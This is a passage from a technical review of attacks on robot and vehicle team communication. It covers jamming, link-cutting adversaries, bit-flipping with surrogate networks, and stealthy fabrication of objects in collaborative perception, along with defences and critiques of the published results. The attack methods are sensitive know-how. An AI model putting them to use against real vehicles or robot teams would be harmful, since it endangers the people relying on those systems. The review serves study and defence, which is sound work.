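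The robots can restore the link by moving closer together. If B comes within 20 metres of A, A can receive its messages again, even though neither robot has moved away from the jammer. However, moving closer reduces the area they search. If each robot sees 30 metres in every direction, two robots 60 metres apart search separate circles. At 20 metres apart, the circles overlap and the pair covers 29% less ground. For a large team spread out in a grid, halving the spacing shrinks the area the grid spans to a quarter.

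Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Robot Target Tracking with Sensing and Communication Danger Zones*, built this ratio of distances into a planner for drones that follow moving targets. The planner knows roughly where the jammer is and requires

Prob(a < δ · c*) ≤ ε,

where c* is the distance to the farthest teammate, δ is the required ratio of distances (2 in the example above) and ε is the accepted risk. To calculate this quickly, the planner adds a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty about the jammer's position. Suppose the farthest teammate is 30 metres away and the standard error of the jammer's position is 10 metres. The drone must then stay 68 metres from the expected position for a risk of 20%, and 81 metres for a risk of 2%.

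In simulation, four drones followed two targets that circled inside the jammed zone. The drones split into two pairs, and each pair flew close together behind one target. Tracking got worse when the jammer's position was less certain or the risk limit was stricter, because the drones kept further away. Liu and colleagues counted only teammates within communication range when they estimated the risk of jamming, so the low risk they report is little evidence of contact between the two pairs.

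### Constant and reactive jammers

A constant jammer transmits all the time. A reactive jammer transmits only when it detects a message. *Efficiency and detectability of random reactive jamming in carrier sense wireless networks* (2018) adds a third type, the random jammer, which alternates between transmitting and resting whether or not anyone is sending.

A constant jammer can also stop robots from sending at all, since many radios wait for a clear channel before they transmit. This makes the jammer fairly easy to notice. Under reactive jamming, the channel seems free and the message goes out normally, but the receiver gets a corrupted version. *A Survey on Wireless Security* (2015) concludes that reactive jammers use less energy and are usually harder to detect. They can be just as damaging. *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021) cites experiments in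 which reactive jamming reduced the throughput of real Wi-Fi networks to nearly zero.

A reactive jammer, unlike a constant one, transmits only when it detects the robots' signals, so signals that reach it too faintly don't trigger it. Robots can make their signals harder to detect by moving closer together and transmitting at lower power. At half the distance, a sender needs only a quarter of the power to deliver an equally strong signal to its teammate.

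Reactive jamming is a particular problem for robots that have learned to communicate little. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' agents mostly sent vectors close to zero, and a designer might save bandwidth by not transmitting these. Suppose a robot then transmits in only five steps out of a hundred, and a reactive jammer blocks all five messages. The jammer is active 5% of the time, yet the team loses everything the robot had to report. Training with random message loss hardly prepares a team for this, because random loss rarely falls on exactly the steps that matter.

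### Splitting the team

Jamming also differs from ordinary loss because it affects every receiver near the jammer. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks for Resilient Cooperation of Multi-Robot Systems* (2024) gives the example of a robot that is joined to its team by two links and loses contact only if both fail. A jammer beside that robot can block reception on both links at once, like the shared outages described earlier, so the second link adds almost no protection.

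If the jammed robot is a relay, the robots on either side of it lose contact with each other too. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026) warns that the failure of a relay can split a swarm, but it also recommends dedicated relays on high-flying, long-endurance aircraft as more robust than a network of equals. A relay at that height has a clear path to its teammates and may be farther from jammers on the ground, but it concentrates the team's traffic at one point. A second relay some distance away would reduce the risk of a split.

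An attacker who knows the network can choose which link to cut. Suppose a team has two groups of three robots, with every robot linked to the other two in its group and a single link between the groups. If one of the seven links fails at random, the team splits one time in seven, but an attacker can split it every time by cutting the link between the groups.

Researchers use a network's algebraic connectivity, λ₂, to measure how close it is to splitting. λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with each robot's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for every pair of linked robots. It is zero exactly when the network is in separate pieces. For the six robots above, λ₂ is 0.44. Cutting a link inside one of the groups leaves it at 0.44 or lowers it to 0.32, depending on the link, while cutting the link between the groups lowers it to 0. *Resilient and Decentralized Control of Multi-level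 Cooperative Mobile Networks to Maintain Connectivity* (2015) assumes that a rational attacker removes the link whose loss lowers λ₂ most. *Connectivity jamming game for physical layer attack in peer to peer networks* (2017) also uses λ₂ to score a jammer, and points out that isolating a node does most harm when several routes pass through it.

λ₂ treats all links alike, which can mislead an attacker or a designer. In a firefighting team, the link from the only robot that sees the fire matters most, even if the network stays connected without it. Standen and colleagues use gradients of the trained networks to find the messages, agents and time steps where interference would have the most effect. They use the method to alter messages, but a white-box attacker could presumably use a similar ranking to decide when to jam.

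One defence is to choose positions that would still work if the attacker cut the most damaging set of links. *Robust Multi-Robot Active Target Tracking Against Sensing and Communication Attacks* (2021) assumes that the attacker sees where the robots have moved and then blocks up to a known number of links for one step. A team of ten has 45 links, so an attacker who can block three has 14,190 combinations to choose from. A limit on the number of links suits an attacker who has to disrupt them one at a time, but a jammer next to one of the ten robots can block all nine of its incoming links at once and may keep blocking them for many steps.

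### Training against an adversary that cuts links

Teams that learn whom to talk to can become dependent on critical links. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied T2MAC, a method in which agents learn which teammates to message, and found that 30% of the links carried nearly 70% of the communication. Their remedy, DMAC, trains an adversary to find and cut critical links, then retrains the team against it.

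The adversary is itself a team of learners, with one for every pair of agents. A team of nine has 36 pairs. At each step, the process runs as follows:

1. The adversary takes in what each agent observes, along with a summary of the agents around it in which nearby agents count for more.
2. For each pair, it decides whether to mask the link. Masking replaces the messages in both directions with nothing.
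3. The agents act on the messages that remain, and the team receives its reward.
4. The adversary earns more when the team earns less and when it has masked fewer links.

Its total reward is

r̂ = 1 / (Σ γᵗ (w₁ · R + w₂ · m) + ξ),

where R is the team's reward at a step, m is the number of masked links, w₁ and w₂ are weights, γ is the discount, and ξ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Consider a single step with both weights equal to 1 and ξ ignored. If the team earns 10 with all links working, the adversary gets 1/10. If masking one link cuts the team's reward to 4, the adversary gets 1/5. If it masks all 36 links and the team earns nothing, it gets only 1/36. It therefore learns to look for a few links that matter, not to cut everything. The formula is awkward if the team's reward can be negative, as in a task that penalises time, because the fraction jumps from very large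 to very negative as the sum passes through zero.

In the second stage, the communication policy trains while the adversary masks its most important links, so the agents have to find other ways to share information. In the StarCraft battle, this training raised the use of the least-used link from 8.2 to 15.2 and lowered that of the most-used link from 47.3 to 42.5. Average use hardly changed, so the team spread its communication more evenly without communicating more.

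Each cell of the table shows T2MAC's win rate, the share of episodes in which the team completed its task, before and after DMAC.

| Task | No attack | Learned attack | Random messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battle, 9 agents | 81.2% → 83.7% | 27.8% → 60.4% | 32.1% → 69.9% |
| Cooperative navigation, 7 agents | 87.4% → 89.5% | 30.1% → 62.7% | 37.7% → 70.1% |
| Traffic Junction, 10 agents | 91.7% → 93.8% | 45.8% → 70.4% | 43.6% → 73.8% |
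| Predator-prey, 8 agents | 88.6% → 90.7% | 37.9% → 66.3% | 39.1% → 74.4% |

The fall in win rate from 81.2% to 27.8%, and the recovery to 60.4%, were measured against an attacker that sends misleading messages, not against jamming. Ma and colleagues trained this attacker by reinforcement learning to minimise the victim's reward, which it knows. The other attack replaces messages with random ones in the valid range. DMAC trains with missing messages, so it is encouraging that the training also helps against false ones, but these win rates do not show how well the team copes with blocked links.

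The learned attack may also not be the worst possible, since random messages in Traffic Junction hurt the original team slightly more than the attacker trained to do the most harm. Ma and colleagues say the retrained team faced "the same attack", which could mean either the attacker trained against the original team or an adaptive one, newly trained against the retrained team.

DMAC did better than two other defences in these tests. Under the learned attack on StarCraft, its win rate was 60.4%, compared with 37.6% for the message-voting method of Sun and colleagues and 33.2% for R-MACRL, which is designed to detect and repair false messages. The reported improvement of up to 81.9% is relative to R-MACRL's win rate, and the absolute gap is about 27 percentage points.

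The penalty on DMAC's adversary doesn't match real jamming. The adversary loses reward for every link it masks, so to isolate one robot in a team of nine it must lose reward for eight links. A real jammer near that robot blocks all eight at once. A better training adversary would choose a position on the map and cut every link whose receiver is too close to it, using the SINR formula to determine which links survive.

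### Choosing a channel and a power level

Robots can also try to keep the links open. *AntiJam* (2010) mentions two early methods, channel surfing (radios switch to another channel) and spatial retreat (radios move out of the jammed area). In December 2025, two studies used MARL to learn more elaborate versions of these methods.

*Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) simulates sender-receiver pairs that share a few channels with one reactive jammer. At every step, each pair chooses a channel and a power level based on the power its receiver senses on each channel, its last choice and how well that choice worked. The pair's reward is the throughput log₂(1 + SINR), minus a penalty for using the same channel as another pair.

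The jammer listens to one channel at a time. Its response depends on whether the total power it senses there is above a threshold, and it then either stays or moves to the next channel in a fixed order. The pairs' choices therefore affect where the jammer will be next, which a pair that looks only at the immediate result would miss.

The researchers coordinated the pairs with QMIX, an established MARL algorithm. Each pair learns a value Qᵢ for its own options, and a mixing network combines these into a value Q_tot for the whole team. The constraint ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 ensures that a higher value for one pair never lowers the team's value, so if each pair picks its own best option, the combination is also best for the team, as QMIX estimates it. The mixing network receives the jammer's state, but the pairs use this network only during training.

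The first tests compared QMIX with a perfect planner that always knows where the jammer is. When pairs may not share a channel, the perfect plan puts one pair on each free channel at full power and one on the jammer's channel, just quiet enough to escape detection. With ten pairs and ten channels, nine pairs transmit at full power and one transmits quietly. With four channels, three transmit at full power, one transmits quietly and six stay silent. QMIX came close to this plan with many channels and fell further behind with only four.

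In the second set of tests, distant pairs could share a channel and signal strength varied at random between episodes. With ten pairs on four channels, QMIX earned an average reward more than 50% higher than two simpler methods did. One keeps a score for every channel and favours those that have worked well or that it has rarely tried. The other stays on its channel until interference rises or its reward drops, then switches to the quietest one. Neither method coordinates the pairs, so the comparison is stronger evidence for coordinated training in general than for QMIX over other MARL algorithms.

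A robot team needs its critical links to work, which higher total throughput doesn't guarantee. The objective adds up the throughput of all pairs and weights every link equally, so a policy can score well while giving little throughput to the one link that carries a warning. The jammer is also fairly simple. It covers one channel at a time, follows fixed rules and doesn't learn from the robots. Abolhassani and colleagues leave learning jammers and multiple jammers to future work.

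### Choosing where to fly

In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Atatcks*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained five drones to relay messages between five pairs of moving ground vehicles while two jammers transmitted constantly from fixed positions. Each drone chooses one of seven moves, including staying put, and one of three power levels, for a total of 21 possible actions. A message has to reach the drone and then its destination, so the slower of the two hops sets the data rate. The reward combines total throughput with a bonus for sharing the work and penalties for collision risk and energy use.

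The drones first learned to stay far from the jammers. Later in training they moved closer again, because staying far from the jammers also kept them far from the vehicles. The SINR formula shows how moving closer can improve reception. Suppose a vehicle is 30 metres from a jammer and a drone is 30 metres further out on the same line. If the vehicle and jammer transmit at equal power, the drone receives the vehicle's signal at a signal-to-jamming ratio of (60/30)², or 4. If the drone retreats 20 metres, the ratio falls to (80/50)², or 2.6. If it moves 15 metres towards the jammer, the ratio rises to (45/15)², or 9.

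Nguyen and colleagues describe this two-stage strategy as emergent, meaning that nobody programmed it. But they also shifted the reward weights from safety to performance during training, which may have caused part of the return towards the jammers.

The size of the gain is unclear. The abstract reports about 50% more throughput than the rule-based baselines, while the results section gives "above 150% and nearly 200%". The figures are consistent if the larger ones are percentages of the baselines' throughput, a gain of 50% to 100%. All results come from a single training run with one random seed, so they may not be typical. The baselines flew towards the vehicles or kept a set distance from other drones, and none took the jammers into account. A rule that avoided the jammers would have been a harder test.

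It is also doubtful whether the drones learned to deal with jammers in general. They observed their own positions but nothing about the jammers, which never moved, so they could simply have learned which parts of this map had bad reception. The two jammers stood less than nine metres apart in an area 120 metres wide, so they acted almost like one. Moving the jammers to new positions after training would be a fairer test.

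### Agreeing on a countermeasure without a channel

Most countermeasures require two robots to make the same choice, such as which channel to switch to or where to meet, but the jammer may have blocked the channel they would use to agree.

In frequency hopping, the sender and receiver change channels in a secret order, so a jammer that can't cover every channel can't predict which one to jam next. Both sides need the secret beforehand, however, and they can't exchange it over a jammed channel. *RIS-Jamming* (2023) calls this a circular dependency and describes a solution by Strasser and colleagues in which the two sides hop at random until they happen to meet, which is much slower. With 20 channels, they would be on the same one only 5% of the time. *Frequency hopping does not increase anti-jamming resilience of wireless channels* (2015) proves that if no single channel can carry data without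 a shared secret, hopping among them without one can't either.

A team can avoid the problem by loading the secret before it sets out, but an attacker who captured a robot would learn the hopping order and the keys.

The system of Abolhassani and colleagues needs no messages between sender-receiver pairs during operation, but it treats each pair as a single agent. If the sender and receiver were separate robots, the receiver would have to tell the sender how much interference it senses and know which channel the sender will use next. The simulation assumes both. A real team would need a protected link to exchange this information, or a policy that both robots can run on the same information.

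In *Resilient Multi-Robot Target Tracking with Sensing and Communication Danger Zones*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) assume that a jammed robot must recover without its team's help. Their robots plan by optimisation instead of reinforcement learning, and start without knowing where the jammers are. When a robot loses contact, it estimates where the interference comes from and leaves the area while tracking targets with its own sensors. Once it can communicate again, it broadcasts this estimate so that its teammates can avoid the area. The others therefore benefit only after one robot has been jammed and has escaped. If a robot loses its sensors but not its radio, the whole team can react at once.

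After the escape, the robot and its team have different estimates of where the targets are. They can't simply average them as independent measurements, because both include what the team knew before the robot lost contact. Li and colleagues use covariance intersection, which allows for this overlap:

Σₘ⁻¹ = ω · Σ₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω) · Σ₂⁻¹.

Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe the uncertainty of the two estimates, Σₘ describes the uncertainty of the merged estimate, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. If both estimates of a position have a variance of 4, the merged estimate does too. Treating the two estimates as independent would give a variance of 2 and make the team too confident.

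In simulations with two robots, sharing the location kept the second robot out of the jammed area. When the robots escaped but shared nothing, they clustered in the centre and tracked poorly. These results depend on generous assumptions: the jammers don't move, communication has no range limit outside the jammed areas, and a robot can locate a jammer from inside its zone. This group and Liu and colleagues also flew small drones. Liu and colleagues marked the danger zones with paper disks on the floor, and Li and colleagues used a similar setup. The flights tested how the drones moved around a jammed area, but not how their radios performed under interference.

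A robot also has to work out that it is being jammed. In *Federated Agentic AI for Wireless Networks* (2026), each drone uses a small language model to interpret its situation. If the drone's position and speed are normal but it has lost its link to the leader, the model can infer that the link is jammed. The drone then chooses whether to change roles, rearrange the network or switch channels. However, a hill or a broken antenna would produce the same evidence. If several drones react separately, two of them may also take over as leader.

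When jamming splits a team into groups, robots within each group can still coordinate. *Multi-robot coordination for connectivity recovery after unpredictable environment changes* (2025) considers robots that form a chain of relays between a base station and a goal. If links break, no central computer can reach every robot, so the separated groups run a distributed algorithm to look for a new chain, which they can find only if one exists.

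A simpler approach is to agree on a rule in advance, such as returning to the last place with good reception after ten steps without receiving a message. The rule requires no messages once jamming starts, but both robots must detect the problem. In the earlier example, A can't hear B, but B still hears A, so the rule doesn't make B turn back. If every message listed the teammates its sender had recently heard, B would find its own name missing from A's messages and could move closer.

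## Altered messages and their effect on the team

Altered messages are harder to detect than jamming because they still arrive on time and in the right format, while jamming stops messages from arriving. Altering messages requires more access than jamming does. Once an attacker has that access, the damage depends much more on which parts of a message it changes than on how many.

### Copying the robots and choosing the bits

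In *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker that intercepts the robots' 16-bit messages and flips bits in them. It is a black-box attacker, with no access to the robots' networks or the reward they were trained on. But it is unusually well informed, because it has recordings of what each robot observed, received and did, and during the attack it sees every robot's current observation and message. Wu and colleagues suggest that malware or an insecure network could supply this data.

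The attacker first trains a copy of each robot's action policy, called a surrogate, which predicts the robot's action from its observation and messages. It then trains a second network to choose which bits to flip, using the surrogates to predict how the robots would react. This training happens offline, so the team sees nothing unusual while the attacker learns.

Because the attacker doesn't know the team's reward, it needs a substitute to tell it which reactions are harmful:

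R_adv = −(1/N) · Σ log π̂ⱼ(aⱼ | oⱼ, mⱼ), summed over all N robots.

π̂ⱼ is the surrogate for robot j, aⱼ is the robot's action, and oⱼ and mⱼ are its observation and messages. An action that the surrogate considers 90% likely adds 0.1 to the sum, and one that it considers 1% likely adds 4.6. The attacker therefore learns to push robots towards actions they would rarely take, on the assumption that a trained team rarely does things that hurt it. This is only a rough guide to harm, since an unusual action can also be harmless. A penalty for every flipped bit keeps the changes small.

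Wu and colleagues tested the attack on three tasks. In predator-capture-prey, the capture robots are blind and find the prey only through messages from three robots that can see, so each capture robot receives 48 bits per step. In partially observable predator-prey, four predators see the prey only when it is close and can tell one another where it is. In speaker-listener, the possible targets are three coloured landmarks.

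### Chosen flips and random flips

In simulation, flipping the chosen bits hurt the team more than flipping the same number at random, in all three tasks and whatever the number of bits. The table shows how much reward the team lost per flipped bit. The middle column is for a white-box version of the attack, which used the robots' real networks and reward.

| Task | Chosen with copied networks | Chosen with real networks | Random |
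|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-capture-prey | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partially observable predator-prey | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Speaker-listener | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Random flips do little because they rarely hit the right combination. Suppose a capture robot turns the wrong way only if two particular bits of its 48 both flip. Flipping four bits at random changes both about once in 188 attempts. An attacker who knows which bits matter needs only two flips and succeeds every time. In predator-capture-prey, the trained attacker flipped about 7.5% of the bits, or three to four of the 48.

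Random errors also change direction from step to step. One wrong message sends the robot left and the next sends it right, so part of the error cancels over many steps. The trained attacker can push the robot the same way at every step.

In partially observable predator-prey, randomly flipping message bits made almost no difference, no matter how many were flipped. Wu and colleagues explain that the predators also rely on their own sensors. However, flips chosen by an attacker made predators ignore prey they could see. A team that tolerates noise well may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker.

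### The 201% fall in reward

The group repeated the comparison on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, with only three episodes per task. It reports that chosen flips reduced the reward by an average of 201% relative to random flips across the three tasks. The published results include no physical run without an attack, so they don't show how far the reward fell from the team's normal performance.

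The table below gives the average rewards from the physical trial. The percentages are recalculated from these averages.

| Task | Chosen flips | Random flips | Difference | Relative to random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-capture-prey | −0.71 | −0.18 | −0.53 | −294% |
| Predator-prey, main table | −0.71 | 0.02 | −0.73 | −3,650% |
| Predator-prey, average of the four robots | −0.78 | −0.02 | −0.76 | −3,800% |
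| Speaker-listener | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.22 | −105% |

Predator-prey has two rows because the paper's main table and appendix give different results. In the main table, the predator-prey entry for chosen flips is identical to the predator-capture-prey entry, including the standard deviation and the number of collisions, which looks like a copying error. The appendix lists each robot separately, and those values average −0.78. The result for random flips also seems to be missing a minus sign.

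Dividing by a baseline as small as 0.02 produces very large percentages. With the main table's values, the average over all three tasks would be about 1,350%. The average over predator-capture-prey and speaker-listener alone is about 200%, so the published 201% probably excludes predator-prey, although the paper describes that figure as covering all three tasks.

Percentage changes in reward are a poor measure here because the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every reward wouldn't change how the robots behave, but it would turn the 294% fall in predator-capture-prey into a 65% fall (from 0.82 to 0.29).

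Contact with the target is easier to interpret, because each task is about reaching the target. The values appear to be the share of time steps in which a robot touched its target. The listener touched its target 34% of the time under random flips and 0% under chosen flips. For the capture robots, contact fell from 29% to 5%. All seven robots listed in the appendix did worse on both reward and contact under chosen flips. Chosen flips very probably do more harm on real robots too, but three episodes are too few to show how much more.

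Wu and colleagues name wildfires, traffic control and search and rescue as reasons to study such attacks, but their three tasks are small games of pursuit and navigation. They also mention jamming, although every message arrives in their experiments. They suggest a parity bit as a defence, but the robots have neither that nor any other way to check their messages.

### Choosing the robot, the message and the moment

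Standen and colleagues' white-box attacker calculates how strongly a small change in each message would affect the receiving robot's scores for its possible actions. It alters the most influential messages to the most sensitive robot, but only at steps where that robot's sensitivity exceeds a threshold. Each altered message must stay within a distance of 1 from the original.

The attacker also has to decide which wrong action to aim for. Suppose a robot gives its three actions scores of 10, 9.8 and 2. The simplest attack pushes it towards anything but its first choice. It will probably switch to the second, which does the team almost no harm. The maximum loss, as Standen and colleagues call it, targets the worst action, which does the most harm but is harder to bring about. Their weighted loss is a compromise that weights each alternative by how much worse it is than the first choice, so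 the third action counts 40 times as much as the second (8 against 0.2).

The largest effect came in a version of Traffic Junction with four crossings and up to 20 cars. The table shows the average number of collisions when attacks occurred in about half of the time steps. The last two attacks use older timing methods, which Standen and colleagues combined with randomly chosen messages and the simplest aim.

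| Attack | Collisions, observation sharing | Attacked steps in which the car's action changed, observation sharing | Collisions, RIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | – | 0.16 |
| Maximum loss | 18.03 | 99% | 0.11 |
| Timed by the gap between best and worst scores | 15.23 | 96% | 0.17 |
| Timed by the ratio of best to worst scores | 0.16 | 100% | 0.41 |

The attack in the last row changed the car's action every time it struck, yet it caused almost no extra collisions. Cars in this task can only stop or go. The team loses 10 points for a collision but only 0.01 for each extra step a car spends on the road, so one unnecessary wait does a thousandth of the damage of a crash. The attack probably struck mostly when it made little difference whether the car stopped or went. Ranked by the number of changed actions, it would be the strongest attack in the table.

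Timing also seems to explain most of the damage from the other two attacks. With only two actions, "anything but the first choice" and "the worst action" are the same, so the aim alone should make little difference. Yet the gradient-based attack lowered the average reward from −28.2 to only about −31 with the loss for the simplest aim, and to about −218 with the maximum loss. This is probably because the attacker also used the chosen loss to decide when to strike and whom. With the simplest loss, the attacker tends to strike when the car's decision is easy to change, rather than when a wrong decision would do more harm, as with the maximum loss.

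Which messages the attacker altered mattered much less here. With the maximum loss, altering random messages gave the team a reward of −227.7, slightly worse than the −218.4 from altering the most influential ones. Across all tasks, Standen and colleagues found that picking the most influential messages worked about as well as random picking, or better, in 29 of 30 scenarios.

### Attacks that helped the team

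Some attacks raised the team's reward. In a navigation task, the RIAL team normally earned 0.68, but it earned 1.38 when one of the older attacks struck in about a quarter of the steps. Standen and colleagues attribute such results to local optima. A trained policy can settle on a strategy that is better than any slight variation of it but not the best available. An attack that forces the robot to depart from that strategy may lead it to a better one. They acknowledge that this undermines their method's assumption that a robot's own scores reliably identify its worst action.

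The way the researchers grouped the episodes may also have contributed. They could not fix the share of attacked steps in advance, so they sorted results by how often the attacker struck. An attacker that strikes only when a robot's scores cross a threshold may strike rarely in easy episodes and often in difficult ones. The episodes with few attacks would then be easier, on average, than those run without attacks.

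The navigation result fits this explanation. The attack changed the victim's action in 17% of the steps it attacked, or about 4% of all steps, which seems too few to double the reward. The same doubt applies to the highest collision figure for RIAL in Traffic Junction, 0.67 at the highest attack rate, because the attack that produced it changed almost none of the victim's actions.

### Whether learned messages are safer

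Comparing RIAL, whose messages are learned, with observation sharing, which sends raw sensor readings, doesn't show that learned messages are safer, because the two methods differ in several other ways. One is the spacing between valid messages. In these tests, a RIAL message consisted of two numbers, each either 1 or −1, so the nearest valid messages were 2 apart. The attacker could move a message by at most 1, so it could never turn one valid message into another.

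Standen and colleagues suggest rounding each message to the nearest valid one, which would undo any change too small to bring the message closer to a different valid one. An attacker would then have to replace the whole message with another valid one. Standen and colleagues did not test that attack on RIAL. Wu and colleagues' attacker does something very similar when it flips bits, and it succeeded against learned messages.

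The teams may also rely on their messages to different degrees. A RIAL message here carries at most two bits, so the cars may drive mainly by their own observations. As with jamming, only a score without messages would show how much of RIAL's apparent robustness comes from relying little on them.

RIAL was not robust in every task. In the navigation task, several attacks reduced its reward from 0.68 to roughly zero when they occurred in three quarters of the steps. In one version of predator-prey, its reward fell from 35.5 to 29.7, though the robots caught as many prey as before and only took longer.

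A fair test would compare learned and raw messages of the same size and format, with an attack limit that accounts for how far apart valid messages are. Standen and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to other communication methods.

### Shared features in vehicle perception

Much of the other work on altered messages concerns collaborative perception, in which connected vehicles share sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own view. The vehicles usually learn from labelled scenes instead of by trial and error, but they send feature maps, which are similar to learned messages. A feature map is a large grid of numbers from the middle of a neural network.

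Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) published an early study of attacks that alter messages, *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*. They simulated groups of vehicles from real laser scans of traffic and let one vehicle change each number in its feature map by up to 0.1. They measured average precision, a score up to 100 that falls when a vehicle misses objects or reports false ones. Random noise within the same limit had no effect, but changes chosen by a white-box attacker cut the score of a group of two from 82.2 to 7.6.

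A simple model shows why the difference is so large. Suppose the receiver's decision depends on a weighted sum of n numbers in the message, each with weight w or −w, and the attacker may change each number by up to ε. If the attacker raises the numbers with positive weights by ε and lowers the rest by ε, the changes add up and the sum shifts by n · ε · w. Random changes between −ε and ε mostly cancel, so the typical shift is only ε · w · √(n/3).

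The chosen change is therefore √(3n) times as effective, or about 10 times for the 32 values in a TarMAC message and 173 times for a feature map of 10,000 numbers. Real networks aren't linear, but many behave roughly this way over a small range, so large messages are easy to attack with changes too small to notice.

Adding honest vehicles weakened the attack. With one attacker among four vehicles, the score fell from 89.9 to 52.3, while with six vehicles it fell from 92.9 to 76.2. The attacker's influence is diluted in the same way as in CommNet's average.

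The damage doesn't depend only on the attackers' share of the group, however. Attackers made up half of the group in two tests, but the score fell to 7.6 with one attacker in a group of two and only to 35.1 with three coordinated attackers in a group of six. The honest vehicles in the larger group may have helped by seeing the same objects from several angles. Coordination also mattered, as three attackers that calculated their changes separately reduced the score only to 51.6.

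The attacker also has to work fast, because the vehicles exchange feature maps about ten times a second. Tu and colleagues allowed it only one round of calculation per frame. When it started afresh on each frame, the score with two vehicles fell only to 57.0. The score fell to 7.6 when it refined the changes from the previous frame instead, which works because the scene hardly changes in a tenth of a second.

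### Altering one object instead of the whole scene

The attack by Tu and colleagues does so much damage that it is now easy to detect. *Pretend Benign* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that attacks that alter everything produce many false objects, so a comparison with what other vehicles see exposes these attacks. Newer attacks add, remove or move a single object.

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared old and new attacks in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced one of the newer attacks in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* and also ran it in real-world experiments. The table shows how much each attack changed average precision without a defence, and how often two defences, ROBOSAC and CAD, stopped it. ROBOSAC looks for vehicles whose data changes the group's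 detections, and CAD makes vehicles exchange maps of free and occupied space.

| Attack | Change in average precision | Stopped by ROBOSAC | Stopped by CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the whole scene (2021) | −62.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Add one false object (2024) | −1.9 | 12% | 84% |
| Add one false object where honest vehicles see least (2026) | −1.8 | 15% | 32% |

Average precision barely changes in the last two rows because it covers every object in the scene. A single false car directly ahead can still make a vehicle brake hard, so a small drop in average precision is weak evidence of safety.

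The 2026 attack uses the shared data to find areas that the honest vehicles see poorly, and can hide its false object only there. Extra vehicles therefore help in a second way, by leaving fewer such areas. The attack also becomes harder to hide the longer it lasts. When the false object stayed for three more frames, the share of attacks that CAD stopped rose from 32% to 63%.

Removing a real object can be as dangerous as adding a false one. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that removes real objects by exploiting attention, which TarMAC also uses.

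In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), the attacker controls one vehicle in the group. It adds or removes no objects and only shifts the apparent position of one real car, by at most half a metre per frame. The victim's tracking software combines successive frames, so the small shifts build up to an error of about 1.4 metres. The software that predicts where the car will go then increases this error to between three and five metres. The car seems to be moving into the victim's lane, so the victim brakes.

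In simulated traffic, the predicted path came within three metres of the victim in 19% to 50% of scenarios, depending on the vehicles' networks and on what the attacker knew. On data recorded by real vehicles, this happened in only 7% to 11% of scenarios, or three to five out of about 45. When the simulated victim could react to what it perceived, it braked without cause in 9 of 12 cases. In another ten cases, the attack moved the apparent position of an approaching car away from the victim, and the risk of collision rose in four of them. These samples are small, and the researchers had selected scenarios in which the other car was already close.

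Unlike in the 2021 study, honest vehicles offered little protection. Increasing their number from one to three weakened this attack only slightly. In most of the tests, the attacker multiplied its own features around the target car by two or three, so they outweighed the honest ones. Tu and colleagues' attacker could not do this because it could change each number by only 0.1. Their finding that larger groups are safer therefore depends on a limit that a real attacker can ignore unless the receivers enforce it. The attack succeeded less often without amplification, but amplification makes the features around the target car look abnormal to anyone who checks that small area.

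An altered message can also slow the receiver down instead of misleading it. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) changed messages so that the receiving vehicle needed much more computing time to process them. On a real vehicle testbed, the delay grew more than 90-fold, to over three seconds per frame. A car travelling at ten metres per second covers more than 30 metres in that time. The result is the same as with a very slow link, even though the radio works perfectly.

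### When an attack on a copy works on the real team

White-box attacks are realistic only if the attacker can obtain the networks or a good enough copy. Copied networks were almost as useful to Wu and colleagues' attacker as the real ones in both pursuit tasks, and about three quarters as useful in speaker-listener. Tu and colleagues, however, initially found that an attack prepared on a separately trained copy lowered the score only from 82.2 to 81.3.

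Wu and colleagues' surrogates learned from the team's real messages, so they respond to the same code as the robots. Tu and colleagues' first copy had the same design and training data as the victim, but it developed its own internal code. Two networks can store identical information in a different order, so a change that is harmful in one code may be meaningless in the other. Recording real messages and training the copy to produce similar ones strengthened the attack, which lowered the score to 72.5, but it was still far weaker than with the real networks.

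This may be easier for an attacker when the vehicles come from different manufacturers. To work together, such vehicles have to translate their features into a common format, which also solves the attacker's problem of mismatched codes. Zhang, Zhang and Mao trained their attack on one type of network and used it, through such a format, against a vehicle with another type. The attack moved the target car as intended in 87.5% of cases, compared with 73.3% when both vehicles had the same type of network.

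Attacks now also need less contact with the victim's system. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) presents an attack that never tests its changes on that system. On one common design, it reduced average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1, to 0.67, against an upper bound of 0.87. The original attack of Lin and colleagues reduced it further, to 0.62. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026) studies attackers who prepare everything in advance from their own driving records, including attackers who know nothing about the victim's system.

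Small updates to the team's networks may not help much either. Wu and colleagues trained their robots for another 10,000 episodes without letting the attacker learn anything new, and the attack became only slightly less effective. Encryption would make it harder for an outsider to record the messages needed to make a good copy, but it would not stop a compromised robot, which can read its teammates' messages and may carry the same network.

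## Forged senders and compromised robots

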